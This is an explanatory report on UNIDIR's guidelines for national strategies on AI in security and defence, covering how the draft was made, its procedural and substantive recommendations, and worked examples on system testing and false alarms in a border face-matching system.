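# UNIDIR's guidelines for national strategies on AI in security and defence

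## What the guidelines are and how the draft was made

In October 2024 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, written by Yasmin Afina, a researcher in its Security and Technology Programme. The draft makes 103 recommendations to governments on how to write, adopt, carry out and review a national strategy for artificial intelligence in security and defence. Such a strategy is a government document that sets aims, responsibilities, limits and a plan for AI in these areas. The guidelines are voluntary, and a government may follow only some of them. UNIDIR published the final version, *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI*, on 19 October 2026.

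UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the United Nations, based in Geneva and dependent on voluntary contributions. On its page *Security and Technology*, UNIDIR says the programme's task is to develop tools and ideas to reduce threats to international security from digital transformation. The institute's work on AI now has a permanent platform, the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security (UNIDIR, 2026).

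As a research institute, UNIDIR cannot make rules for states. A notice in the draft attributes its views to the author alone, and Afina writes more than once that the guidelines "do not seek to be prescriptive". Some of the duties she mentions are still binding. For example, she writes that AI in security and defence must comply with international law. That obligation comes from the law itself, so it applies even to governments that ignore the guidelines.

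Afina wrote the guidelines for governments with and without a strategy. Those that have none, or have only begun one, can use the guidelines to build up their capacity, while the others can use them as a reminder of the policy, legal and ethical questions. She advises both groups against waiting for a perfect document, and compares the task to writing a national cybersecurity strategy, which governments refine as they carry it out.

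### Why UNIDIR took up the subject

By 2024 more and more countries had national policies on AI, but most left out security and defence or barely touched on them. According to UNIDIR, only a handful had a section on the subject, and even fewer were devoted entirely to it. The draft gives no exact number and names no countries.

International bodies, meanwhile, had been asking for such strategies. In July 2023, the UN Secretary-General recommended that member states "urgently develop national strategies on responsible design, development and use of artificial intelligence" in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief for the following year's Summit of the Future.

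Two more calls came from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Dutch ministries of foreign affairs and defence organised the first summit in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted some 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities, think tanks and civil society. In paragraph 19 of the summit's Call to Action, REAIM (2023) invited states to draw up national "frameworks, strategies and principles" for responsible military AI. Afina instead cites paragraph 5 for the stronger claim that the summit recognised national strategies as key to responsible military AI, but in that paragraph the signatories only acknowledge existing work by others, including national strategies.

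The second summit met in Seoul in September 2024, a few weeks before the draft appeared. Its Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) went a little further and stressed "the importance of establishing national strategies", along with principles, standards, policies and, where appropriate, legislation. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, according to *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. The commentary mainly argues that the Blueprint will not advance the governance of military AI unless countries commit resources to it. A third REAIM text, from 2026, builds on the first two and stresses helping states develop "policies, frameworks and guidelines".

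The Blueprint lists principles that a strategy might include, for example that humans remain responsible for the effects of military AI and can never transfer that responsibility to machines. But neither the Blueprint nor the Call to Action explains how to write a strategy. A defence ministry acting on either text would still have had to work out whom to consult, what to assess and in what order. UNIDIR set out to provide guidance on these steps.

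### The case for having a strategy

UNIDIR lists ten reasons for a state to have a strategy, and about half of them concern how the government organises its work. Before officials can write a strategy, they have to survey the technology and find out who is involved in the public sector and in industry. The strategy then settles who does what. It gives ministries, agencies and companies a common framework so that they do not apply the same laws and ethical guidelines in conflicting ways. It also helps them manage the changes that AI brings to their organisations. A government that has stated its aims can also direct money and staff towards them.

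Another reason is public oversight. People are better able to object if they know what the state intends to do with AI and within what limits. This benefit depends on publication, but the draft lets a state keep all or part of its strategy secret.

Afina also expects a strategy to reduce risk, because a government writing one has to identify the dangers of the systems it wants and plan measures against them. She thinks this is especially important because AI is dual-use, meaning the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, and because civilian development is moving very fast. The strategy can also turn general talk of "responsible AI" into requirements on matters such as bias and data handling.

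The remaining reasons concern relations with other states. When a state explains its aims and methods, which diplomats call a confidence-building measure, other states have less cause to misread them and can cooperate with it more easily. A state can also use the strategy to set out how it interprets international law. States broadly accept that international law applies to AI in security and defence, but they have no general agreement on how, so each government has to do some of the interpretation itself.

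All of these are expectations. Afina cites no country in which a strategy has had these effects, and so few defence strategies existed in 2024 that there was little experience to cite. The claims about internal order are probably the safest, because a government gets much of that benefit from making the survey and assigning the tasks, even if the finished document is mediocre. The claims about other states are less certain because they depend on how those states read the document and whether they believe it.

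### Why "security" as well as "defence"

The REAIM texts deal with the military domain. UNIDIR chose a wider scope that also includes policing, border control, intelligence and the protection of critical infrastructure. Afina's first reason is that "security" and "defence" have no universally accepted definitions, and many uses of AI don't clearly belong to one or the other. Counter-terrorism, for instance, is a defence matter in some countries and a security matter in others, so the same tool may come under different ministries and rules.

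Governments in some regions also put the security sector ahead of the armed forces when they develop or buy AI, so a guide to defence alone would be of limited use to them. Some uses fall between security and defence. Afina's example of this "grey zone" is a government that deploys military-grade surveillance equipment to help the police in a national crisis. If the defence ministry's strategy covers only war and the police have no strategy, nobody has planned for that case.

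The wider scope makes the legal work harder because two bodies of law apply. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict between or within states. International human rights law protects individuals against abuses of state power, in peacetime as well as in war. Afina names the right to life, freedom of expression and the ban on arbitrary detention as the rights that most need attention. A police force that uses AI to analyse crime in peacetime has to comply with human rights law, while an army that uses AI to select targets has to comply with both. A government also has to consider humanitarian law before a war begins, since it designs, buys and tests its weapons in peacetime.

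The draft also uses the term "life cycle" throughout to mean all the stages of an AI system, from design or purchase through testing and use to retirement. A United Nations document, A/80/237, calls the same idea a "whole-of-life approach", in which governments look for points where they can intervene, from design and development to decommissioning. Afina cautions that no model of the life cycle is universally accepted and that the stages rarely follow one another in a straight line. For example, engineers may retrain a system already in service and then have to test it again.

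### How Afina and UNIDIR made the draft

Afina began by reviewing national strategies and government policies on AI in security and defence. Many came from UNIDIR's AI Policy Portal, an online collection of AI policies from UN member states and international organisations. She could use only public documents, so the review left out strategies that defence ministries keep secret, and the number of those is not publicly known.

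She also studied the scope, structure and presentation of guides from other fields. These included a 2018 guide to national cybersecurity strategies from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and its partners, 2019 guidelines on investigating violations of humanitarian law, a 2021 code of conduct on AI in military systems, and 2024 draft guidelines on participatory and inclusive AI. The cybersecurity guide is the most similar to UNIDIR's guidelines, since it also explains how a government can develop a national strategy.

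In early 2024, UNIDIR then held four focus groups with state representatives from all five of the UN's regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western Europe and others. It held a separate consultation with people from civil society, industry and universities in the same five regions, and spoke to further experts individually.

Afina also thanks the members of the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) for their contributions. UNIDIR set up this multi-year forum with Microsoft to bring together experts from different sectors and regions. Afina and her colleague Giacomo Persi Paoli describe its first meeting, held in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy, in UNIDIR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2024). Most participants came from industry and research, and UNIDIR invited only selected government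 representatives. Afina does not make clear whether this meeting was the consultation with industry, universities and civil society.

Three people reviewed the text: Persi Paoli, who heads the Security and Technology Programme; Ioana Puscas, also of UNIDIR; and Samuel Segun of the Global Center on AI Governance. The programme's funders were the governments of Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, together with Microsoft. Microsoft was also UNIDIR's partner in a forum whose members advised on the text. These roles do not show that the company shaped any guideline, but the published method includes no account of how Afina weighed advice from firms with a commercial interest in the subject.

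There is little public information about the consultations. The draft identifies the states in the focus groups only by region. It does not list the countries, give the number of participants or summarise their views, and it does not explain how four focus groups covered five regions. RAISE is somewhat more open, with a public list of members and a published report on its first meeting, although some members have chosen to stay off the list. UNIDIR's *RAISE* page states that taking part implies no particular position on security and defence. By contrast, the new edition of the ITU's cybersecurity guide (ITU, 2025) names the organisations involved, including the African Union, INTERPOL and Microsoft.

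Discretion may be justified, because officials talk more freely about military plans when nobody will quote them. But it makes the guidelines harder to judge. Afina writes that the procedural guidelines build on states' good practices, yet none of the draft's nineteen footnotes cites a national strategy. A reader cannot tell which recommendations come from something a government has tried, which from a remark in a focus group and which from Afina's own judgement, or whether states disagreed about any of them. The claim that the draft reflects consultation across all five regions credibly describes whom UNIDIR invited, but it is very weak evidence that states in those regions support the guidelines.

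### The launch and the announced schedule

UNIDIR launched the draft at UN headquarters in New York on 25 October 2024, at a lunchtime event alongside meetings of the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. The programme, UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the development of national strategies on AI* (2024), included a discussion of existing national strategies before the launch. Persi Paoli and Afina spoke for UNIDIR. The other speakers were Camille Petit, France's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament; Major Jamal Mohamed Hassan, technical lead for AI and emerging technologies at Kenya's defence ministry; and Hubert Han, a diplomat at Singapore's embassy in Washington. All three countries already had a stake in the work, France as a funder and Kenya and Singapore as leading supporters of the REAIM process.

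On the draft's publication page, UNIDIR asked for comments from "stakeholders across sectors and domains". It planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2024 and put them on the AI Policy Portal. That left just over nine weeks after the launch for readers to respond and for Afina to revise 103 guidelines, and UNIDIR missed the deadline by almost two years. In a second phase, planned to start in 2025, UNIDIR would write a commentary on each guideline, covering its importance, existing approaches and the academic literature.

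### The structure of the draft

The draft has two chapters. The first contains 37 procedural guidelines on how to develop, adopt, carry out and review a strategy. The second contains 66 substantive guidelines on the questions a strategy should answer. Each guideline has its own number and heading and is about a paragraph long. Afina typically explains in a sentence or two why a matter is important, then sets out what a state "should" do or "should consider".

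Just over half of the procedural guidelines concern work done before a strategy takes effect. The largest group in the second chapter covers the life cycle, mainly because each stage from purchase to retirement has its own guideline. Defence and security applications have five guidelines each, consistent with UNIDIR's decision to treat the two together.

| Chapter | Group | Number of guidelines |
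|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Development and adoption | 19 |
| Procedural | Implementation and review | 10 |
| Procedural | Cooperation | 4 |
| Procedural | Lessons from other fields | 4 |
| Substantive | Data practices | 7 |
| Substantive | Implications of machine learning | 6 |
| Substantive | Public–private partnerships | 3 |
| Substantive | Technology transfer | 5 |
| Substantive | Life cycle management | 9 |
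| Substantive | Human resources | 6 |
| Substantive | Legal compliance | 5 |
| Substantive | Ethics | 5 |
| Substantive | Defence applications | 5 |
| Substantive | Security applications | 5 |
| Substantive | Critical national infrastructure | 3 |
| Substantive | Resilience and preparedness | 7 |

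## Writing, adopting and carrying out a strategy

The procedural guidelines only loosely follow the order in which a government would do the work. For example, Afina recommends in the first guideline that the government consult widely, but she doesn't explain how until the sixth and seventh.

### Setting aims, scope and roles

A government starts by deciding what it wants from AI and how that fits its wider security policy. Afina suggests that working groups of military officers, AI developers, lawyers, ethicists and policymakers do this. The government then turns their vision into objectives and desired outcomes, which should be specific and measurable. Each objective needs an action plan with a timeline, milestones, performance indicators and someone responsible.

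Afina's definitions of "objective" and "outcome" overlap, since both describe what the state wants to achieve. They are easier to tell apart if an objective is something the government does and an outcome is the benefit it expects. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) lists the two separately. The objectives are to become "AI ready", to adopt AI "at pace and scale", to strengthen the British defence AI sector and to influence how AI develops worldwide. The ministry hopes the outcomes will be better decisions, efficiency, new capabilities and more capable personnel. Neither list has a number or a deadline in the strategy's opening summary, so a reader cannot tell from the summary when the ministry will have succeeded.

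The government also needs a scoping document that lists the intended uses of AI, their limits and the criteria for adding or dropping a use. The document might allow AI in aircraft maintenance immediately, but in border surveillance only after a legal review. Another document should define the mandate, powers and limits of each public body. Afina considers this critical because the armed forces, intelligence agencies and police may otherwise claim the same task.

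### Consulting and assessing

Afina recommends that the ministries of defence, foreign affairs, the interior and communications meet regularly with the intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and that one body organise the meetings. Afina also recommends a national network of experts and a formal consultation of universities, civil society and companies for outside advice. The government then decides whether these experts and organisations will also help carry out the strategy.

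The government then makes eight assessments, starting with politics. It considers whether international tensions could interrupt its supplies or leave it dependent on a foreign provider, and whether competition with other states is pushing it to buy too fast. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes such dependence in Britain, which relies on American technology and where politicians fear a "kill switch" that would let the supplier disable a system remotely. At home, the government briefs legislators and gauges public opinion to find out whether the strategy has enough support.

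Officials then review existing rules and standards, including AI policies and regulations, international law, ethical guidelines, and technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Afina advises officials to consult lawyers and ethicists from universities and international organisations as well as from government. The state might also write its own technical standards for AI in security and defence.

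The remaining assessments deal with risk. After studying the dangers of AI itself, the government should make risk assessment compulsory in all its agencies and consider regular audits. It should also study threats from other sources that could affect the use of AI, such as cyberattacks, private military contractors and armed groups.

By this point the government has set its objectives and scope, and the assessments may show that it chose badly. If its lawyers find that a planned surveillance system would be unlawful, for example, it has to change the scope. Afina recommends regular reviews of the scope but does not include one at this stage. A government that follows the guidelines in order would do well to add one.

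### Drafting, adopting and publishing

A working group from several agencies writes the strategy under a fixed mandate and rules of procedure. Public and private stakeholders comment on the text in several rounds. The government then adopts it through its usual procedures and informs everyone who has duties under it.

Guideline 1.17 covers whether to publish the strategy, classify it or produce both a public and a secret version. Afina lists considerations for each option without recommending one. If the strategy is published, citizens and legislators can check the government's actions against its promises, companies can learn what the government will need, and officials without security clearance can read the strategy they have to apply. The main argument for secrecy is that a frank strategy describes weaknesses and future capabilities, which an adversary could exploit. Officials who expect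 publication may leave these out, which would make the strategy less useful to the government.

Issuing two versions avoids some of this conflict, but the public version may contain very little, and readers cannot know what the government has left out. Officials also have to keep the two texts consistent, or agencies will follow different instructions.

The British strategy is public and still appears to be in force. It was on the government's website without a withdrawal notice in May 2026, and no successor is publicly known. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, a June 2026 letter from defence leaders, sets out further actions, such as encouraging all personnel to use AI. In a statement to Parliament recorded in Hansard, the government announced a second document alongside the strategy, on safe and responsible use, to reassure the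 public and Britain's partners.

Publishing the strategy has allowed Parliament to examine it. At a House of Commons committee hearing, the defence official Paul Lincoln answered a question by referring to the strategy's four objectives. The Commons Defence Committee also devoted one section of a report to the strategy and another to roles and responsibilities.

Individual projects remain secret, however. In response to a parliamentary question in February 2026, the minister Luke Pollard declined to give the full scope of a project called AI Enabled Cyber Defence, citing national security (UK Ministry of Defence, *Electronic Warfare*, 2026). Cole and Wilkinson still see a need for mandatory testing and more transparency about how the government puts military AI into practice.

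A public strategy with a secret annex is probably the best default, because much of what the guidelines cover, such as who is responsible and how agencies consult each other, would tell an adversary little. UNIDIR's later road map for governments, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, July 2025), recommends as much transparency as security allows and mentions published strategies as one way to provide it.

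### Who should run the strategy

To carry out the strategy, the government needs a plan with a budget, a timetable and measures of performance. Afina recommends dividing each main action into projects with their own teams and results to deliver. She also wants every agency involved to adopt the plan formally, so that each is committed to its part. The timetable should leave room for changes in technology and regulation.

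A coordinating body manages this work. Afina recommends a lead agency in guideline 2.1, but in guideline 2.2 she leaves open whether the coordinating body should be one agency or a group drawn from several. A single agency can decide quickly and is clearly accountable when work stalls. But if that agency is part of the defence ministry, the police and border guards may think the strategy doesn't concern them. An inter-agency group gives them a say, which suits a strategy that covers security as well as defence. However, its members may be unable to overrule one another, which would prolong disputes.

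The UK Ministry of Defence chose a looser arrangement, with "no single overall owner" for AI. Its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit sets the policy framework, its Defence AI Centre leads on research and technical matters, and together they keep the work coherent. This can work inside one ministry, where both units answer to the same minister. Separate ministries often have no common superior below the head of government, so an inter-agency group needs a chair with the power to settle disputes. Whatever form the body takes, Afina wants it to have a clear mandate, enough resources and a superior to report to.

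### A worked example

Suppose a state has 20 AI systems in service and has tested only 4 of them. It wants to test all 20 within 24 months. These numbers are invented.

| Element | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Objective | Test all 20 systems within 24 months |
| Milestone | 10 systems tested by month 12 |
| Responsible agency | The defence ministry's test centre |
| Budget line | "AI testing": €4 million, or €250,000 for each of the 16 untested systems |
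| Indicator | Number of systems that have completed an agreed test |
| Desired outcome | Fewer failures in use |
| Indicator for the outcome | Failures per 1,000 hours of operation |

At month 12 the test centre has tested only 6 systems. It has completed 2 new tests in the first year instead of 6, so it has to complete 14 in the second year instead of 10. The centre must report and explain the shortfall. The budget line helps identify the cause. If the centre has spent €500,000 of the €1.5 million planned for the first year, the cause is probably not a lack of money. The centre may have too few engineers, or the air force may be refusing to release its systems for testing.

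The coordinating body must then act, for example by arranging for other agencies to lend engineers or getting the air force to hand over its systems. The oversight body checks whether the new timetable is realistic and, if it is not, can require changes, such as taking the most dangerous untested systems out of service until the centre has tested them. The plan should assign these duties in advance, because at month 12 each body has a reason to wait for another to act.

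Even if the centre tests all 20 systems on time, failures may continue because the tests are too easy or too unlike real conditions. The centre could also reach its milestone by testing the simplest systems first and leaving the riskiest until last. The state therefore has to measure failures separately, and should expect the recorded number to rise at first if crews get better at noticing and reporting them.

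### Who should check the work

In guideline 2.6 Afina suggests that the coordinating body could also have an oversight mandate. In guideline 2.8 she advises states to consider a formal oversight body with its own powers, staff and money. She does not say whether the second suggestion replaces the first or adds to it.

Combining the two jobs has advantages. The coordinating body already has the progress reports, and it can correct a problem without waiting for another institution to study it. A government with few AI specialists also avoids recruiting a second team. But the body would be judging its own work. In the example, it could hide its failure by deciding that a paper review counts as a test.

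A reasonable solution is to let the coordinating body oversee the agencies while another body oversees it. A parliamentary committee or the national audit office could do this, so no new institution is needed. The oversight body can also stray into coordination. Afina would let it make "the necessary adjustments" to keep the work on track and convene meetings between agencies, which are close to the coordinating body's own tasks. If the oversight body rewrites the timetable, it will later have to judge its own work. It would be safer for it to demand a correction and let the coordinating body work one out.

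Both bodies need reliable information, so Afina recommends verification through audits, internal assessments and, where appropriate, third-party reviews. In the example, an auditor would confirm that the 6 tests took place. Verification should also preserve technical evidence for investigations after a serious incident.

Finally, the government should review the strategy itself at regular intervals. An audit can show that the test centre is following the plan, but only a review would show that the plan is out of date, perhaps because the armed forces have since bought 10 more systems. The government then uses the findings to write the next edition.

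### Working with other states and learning from other fields

Afina's guidelines on cooperation begin with domestic measures, namely thematic working groups and a framework that records each agency's mandate. For international cooperation, she sees particular promise in bilateral agreements with close allies, because these can be limited to a few sensitive matters. Britain's partnership with Ukraine, signed in August 2026, is an example. According to Cole and Wilkinson, it lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data in return for British research and development.

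Regional cooperation can make systems compatible and support joint projects, for instance against piracy or organised crime. At the international level, Afina advises states to review existing processes and decide what part to play in them. Besides the REAIM summits, she mentions the United States' Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. In *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, Argüello (2026) gives a stronger reason to take part, which is that some risks arise from interactions among systems, doctrines and suppliers, and no state can manage them alone.

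The last four procedural guidelines concern lessons from other fields. Examples from cybersecurity include export controls for intangible goods, emergency response teams and confidence-building measures. Nuclear governance has safety frameworks and methods for separating peaceful from non-peaceful uses. The biological and chemical field has long dealt with dual-use technology, so its rules on access and proliferation may be useful. A state can borrow data-handling practices from civilian AI governance.

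Afina warns that AI differs from all these technologies, but she does not say which of their methods would still work for AI. This matters most for nuclear governance, because inspectors can count and seal nuclear material but not software that anyone can copy. Cybersecurity is a closer match, and UNIDIR's later *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) examines its lessons on cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Afina also asks states to look for overlaps between AI and the other fields, because these may bring new risks as well as opportunities.

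### Can a small state do all this?

The main objection to the procedural guidelines is that they demand too much without saying what matters most. Afina does not rank them. She acknowledges that a strategy takes "considerable resources and time" but gives no estimate of either. She also proposes many new groups, though often only as something to consider. The procedural chapter alone includes:

- working groups on the vision
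- a body to coordinate consultations
- a national network of experts
- a working group on geopolitics
- a drafting group
- a coordinating body for the implementation
- an oversight body
- thematic groups of agencies

A large defence ministry could staff all of these. In a small state, the same five or six officials might have to sit on every one and also write the strategy.

Shortages of this kind affect more than the smallest states. Researchers studying the Kenya Defence Forces found that AI had improved decision-making, but they also found inadequate training, weak coordination between departments, tight finances and slow policy updates (UNIDIR, *AISE26 Posters Presentations*, 2026). More committees would improve coordination only if the forces had trained people to sit on them.

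Afina replies that a strategy is "living" and that a government should treat it as "a necessary first step". This is a good answer to a government that is afraid to start, but it gives no guidance on which parts to write first. A living document also needs someone to review and update it.

Other guides offer more help with choosing which advice to follow. Expertise France's *Guidelines for developing Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Justice and Security* (2025) set out "pathways" for states that develop their own technology, buy it or do both, so a country that buys all its systems can at least see which advice applies to it.

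The July 2025 road map is much shorter than the draft. Only seven of its ten recommendations are for national governments and their defence organisations. These are to adopt a strategy, set up governance structures, ensure transparency and accountability, improve data, manage systems through their whole life cycle, train people and revise military operating rules. For each, Persi Paoli and colleagues state who should act, what they should do and why. They also want the strategy to name priority areas, including uses of AI that the state will avoid.

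This makes the task easier to grasp but answers only part of the objection. Persi Paoli and colleagues number their recommendations but do not explain whether a state with little money should follow them in that order. They acknowledge the need for "political will and resources" without estimating the cost. They even add to the list of institutions, with a permanent steering committee, ethics boards for high-risk projects and joint civilian and military working groups. Their advice to build AI checks into existing procedures, such as purchasing rules and legal reviews of weapons, is more helpful for a small state.

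Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, had developed this idea two months earlier. They describe eight kinds of mechanism that armed forces can use to govern AI, most of which already exist for other equipment:

- national strategies and ethical principles
- research funding and prizes
- purchasing rules
- military doctrine, the shared guidance on how forces fight
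- operating procedures, logbooks and reviews after missions
- rules of engagement, which state when forces may use force
- training
- procedures for retiring or selling old systems

Many armies already have written procedures for drones that lose their radio signal. They could extend these to AI by specifying who may switch a system on, what to check beforehand and how to override it. Rules of engagement could require a human to confirm every target, or confine an autonomous weapon to a certain area and time. Persi Paoli and Afina argue that the chain of command already assigns responsibility for the use of force, so a rule on AI does not have to create that responsibility, though it may clarify it.

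The paper also suggests that a state can publish ethical principles first and write the full strategy later. The principles will change little unless the state builds them into contracts and training, but a handful of officials could write them in a few months.

For armed forces, this is the best answer to the complaint about new bodies. The state in the example could make testing a condition of every new contract, add a check to its operating procedures and record failures in the reviews it already holds after missions. It would still need a separate plan for the 16 untested systems it already owns.

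Persi Paoli and Afina partly acknowledge the limits of this approach. They write in a footnote that such mechanisms are stronger in some states than in others, so the countries with the fewest staff may also have the weakest procedures to build on. The national examples they name come from the United States, France and Australia. The paper covers only the defence sector, so police forces and border agencies have to work out their own equivalents.

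Existing procedures also cannot replace expertise. A purchasing officer can add a testing clause to a contract, but someone still has to judge whether the supplier's test was adequate. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend national training and an international capacity-building programme to build this expertise. Until those produce results, a small state will have to borrow testers from an ally or rely on the company that sold it the system.

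## Deciding what the strategy says

The draft's second chapter has 66 guidelines on the strategy's content. A government that follows them has to make decisions about data and machine learning, buying and managing systems, law and ethics, permitted uses, and emergencies. The numbering restarts in this chapter, so guideline 2.2 below is about error rates, not the coordinating body.

An invented example helps show what the guidelines require. A state buys a foreign system that compares the faces of travellers at its borders with photographs of wanted people and raises an alarm when it finds a match. Of 100,000 travellers who cross the border, 100 are wanted. The supplier promises 99% accuracy, meaning the system flags 99% of wanted people and lets 99% of the others through.

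| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Not wanted | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are right, even though the system works exactly as the supplier promised. Innocent travellers outnumber wanted ones by about 1,000 to 1, so a 1% error rate among innocent travellers produces about ten times as many false alarms as correct ones. An official who knew only the supplier's figure might expect almost every alarm to be right.

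### Data and machine learning

Guideline 2.2 should address this problem. In UNIDIR's draft, Afina notes that AI systems are probabilistic and recommends benchmarks that compare their accuracy with operational needs, the law and ethical guidelines. But she doesn't specify a measure of accuracy, so an agency could adopt the supplier's 99%. A minimum share of correct alarms would be a better benchmark. If the state wants half of the alarms to be correct, it needs a system that flags only about 0.1% of innocent travellers.

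Under guideline 1.4, test data should be separate from training data and reflect the conditions in which the system will work. If the supplier had tested its system on 1,000 wanted people and 1,000 others, it would have recorded 990 correct alarms and 10 false ones, and could truthfully have reported that 99% of alarms were right. Afina also advises states to control developers' access to the test data, because developers could otherwise tune the system to the test.

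Training data should be accurate, diverse and representative. Afina suggests a national repository of approved data sets, and she wants agencies to collect data lawfully and to clean, check and update them regularly. At the border, agencies should do the same with the list of wanted people. If a court has cancelled a warrant but the photograph is still on the list, the system will raise a false alarm even when it matches the face correctly.

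When the right data are missing or too sensitive, developers use substitutes. Proxy data are indirect indicators, such as a phone's movements in place of its owner's. Synthetic data are artificial, such as computer-generated faces. Afina notes that intelligence and surveillance rely heavily on proxies, and that synthetic data may be of poor quality or unrepresentative. She wants the state to adopt good practices for both and to consider how to oversee their use. Generated faces might fill gaps in the border system's training data, but testing the system on them would be poor evidence of how it treats real travellers.

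Many AI systems are also "black boxes": people cannot follow how they reach a result. Afina wants systems to be explainable where possible, especially in high-risk uses such as identifying military targets. Where that is impossible, the state should at least decide who oversees the system and who is accountable for its results. Her other measures include testing systems in rare situations, trying out new ones in controlled settings called "regulatory sandboxes", continuing to evaluate systems once they are in service, and publishing test reports that leave out secrets.

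The guideline on open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, is the least helpful in this group. Afina tells states to balance innovation against the sensitivity of security and defence, but doesn't explain how. The question is important for states that buy their technology, because they can inspect an open model and run it without depending on a supplier, although an adversary can inspect it too.

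### Buying, selling and managing systems

Afina recommends a single national framework for the life cycle, so that agencies do not manage the same technology in conflicting ways. New systems should enter service in phases. When a system is retired, a designated agency should oversee any second-hand sale and the destruction of its data. The border agency might try its system at one crossing first, and would have to delete the stored faces when it retires the system.

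A state that exports AI needs rules for sales by its own government and by companies on its territory. Afina is strictest about non-government buyers. The state should vet them, and a licensing body should approve or reject each sale. She also wants responsible buyers to have fair access to the technology. This may conflict with tight controls, and she leaves each state to find the balance.

When the state partners with industry, it keeps the power to enforce the strategy, but it should define the companies' duties and settle who owns the resulting intellectual property. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) is a voluntary counterpart for companies.

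In the guidelines on staff, Afina recommends competitive salaries and career paths for AI specialists, legal and ethical training for developers, and technical training for policymakers. Under guideline 6.3, users should learn a system's limits and the law that applies to it. Border guards would need to know that about ten out of eleven alarms are wrong, which would give them reason to respond to an alarm by checking a passport rather than making an arrest.

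### Is the advice enough for states that buy?

Most states will buy or license military AI, as Argüello points out in her July 2026 brief for the NPSGLOBAL Foundation. UNIDIR's draft protects them mainly through the local acceptance test, in which the buyer tries the system in its own conditions. Afina considers this test particularly critical for foreign and off-the-shelf products, because their makers did not tailor them to the buyer. The border agency would test the system with its own cameras and lighting and a realistic mix of travellers, and count both kinds of error. The contract should let the agency refuse the system if the results are too poor.

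The draft has a gap because guideline 4.2, which adds feedback to the seller before and after the sale, covers purchases from foreign governments, and a border agency may well buy from a foreign company. In guideline 4.3, Afina discusses companies that sell to foreign governments, but from the point of view of the company's home state.

An acceptance test also cannot protect the buyer from later changes. Argüello warns that a state may think it is acquiring a capability when it is "importing dependency". She proposes five questions for a state to answer before it signs a contract. For the border system they would be roughly these:

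- Can the supplier update the system or switch it off from abroad, and who has to agree?
- Could sanctions, export controls or an order from the supplier's government interrupt the service?
- Will the state receive the logs and test results, and may it run its own tests?
- Who investigates a failure, and who can suspend the system?
- Can the state change supplier without losing its data or its ability to run the border?

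The draft has no guideline on remote updates or on the danger of lock-in to one supplier. Repeated evaluation might show that an update has made the system worse, but the agency can reject the update only if the contract allows it. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) recommends that American criminal justice agencies seek independent validation instead of relying on suppliers' claims, and that their contracts include enforceable performance standards and rights to data, audits and termination.

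The pathways in Expertise France's December 2025 guidelines concern an earlier decision, whether to buy at all. They are part of EL PACCTO 2.0, the European Union's programme with Latin America and the Caribbean against organised crime. Afina has guidelines on development and on procurement, but does not ask states to compare the two options.

Argüello's brief is more useful than the draft when a state negotiates a contract, because officials can turn each question into a clause. It covers accuracy and bias much less thoroughly, so a buyer could use the draft to write the specification and tests, and Argüello's questions to write the contract. Neither gives a small state much bargaining power. Argüello recognises this and wants international cooperation to provide model clauses and expertise, but until that exists, a supplier with few competitors can refuse the terms.

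### Law and ethics

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Afina recommends carrying out this legal review during design, purchase, testing and adoption, and then periodically while the weapon is in service. She also wants states to develop technical monitoring that flags changes affecting a system's ability to comply with the law.

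The advice to review a system again after it changes is some of the best in the draft. An AI system may behave differently after an update, whereas an artillery shell stays much the same after its review. Afina does not specify how large a change should trigger a new review, so the strategy has to, or each agency will decide for itself.

Guideline 9.3 extends repeated legal reviews to military systems that are not weapons. This could matter for software that recommends targets, because an army might argue that a program that only gives advice needs no Article 36 review. But the sentence on reviews refers to "these weapon systems", apparently by mistake, which makes the recommendation unclear.

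The legal basis for reviewing military AI throughout its life has strengthened since the draft. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58. As Argüello notes, it reaffirms that international law applies at every stage, including sale and procurement.

When the face-matching system is used for ordinary border control in peacetime, it raises questions under human rights law rather than Article 36. Afina asks states to explain how they will comply with that law, including through due process. The system will flag 999 innocent people, so the state needs to give them a quick way to challenge an alarm, or some may be detained arbitrarily. Some of these travellers may be seeking asylum, so the state also has to consider refugee law, which Afina also lists as relevant.

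Afina treats bias under ethics but warns that racial bias can also lead to breaches of the law. Her remedies include representative data, audits, corrective measures and advice from the groups most at risk. EL PACCTO 2.0 warns that the data behind security and justice algorithms tend to under-represent women and vulnerable groups.

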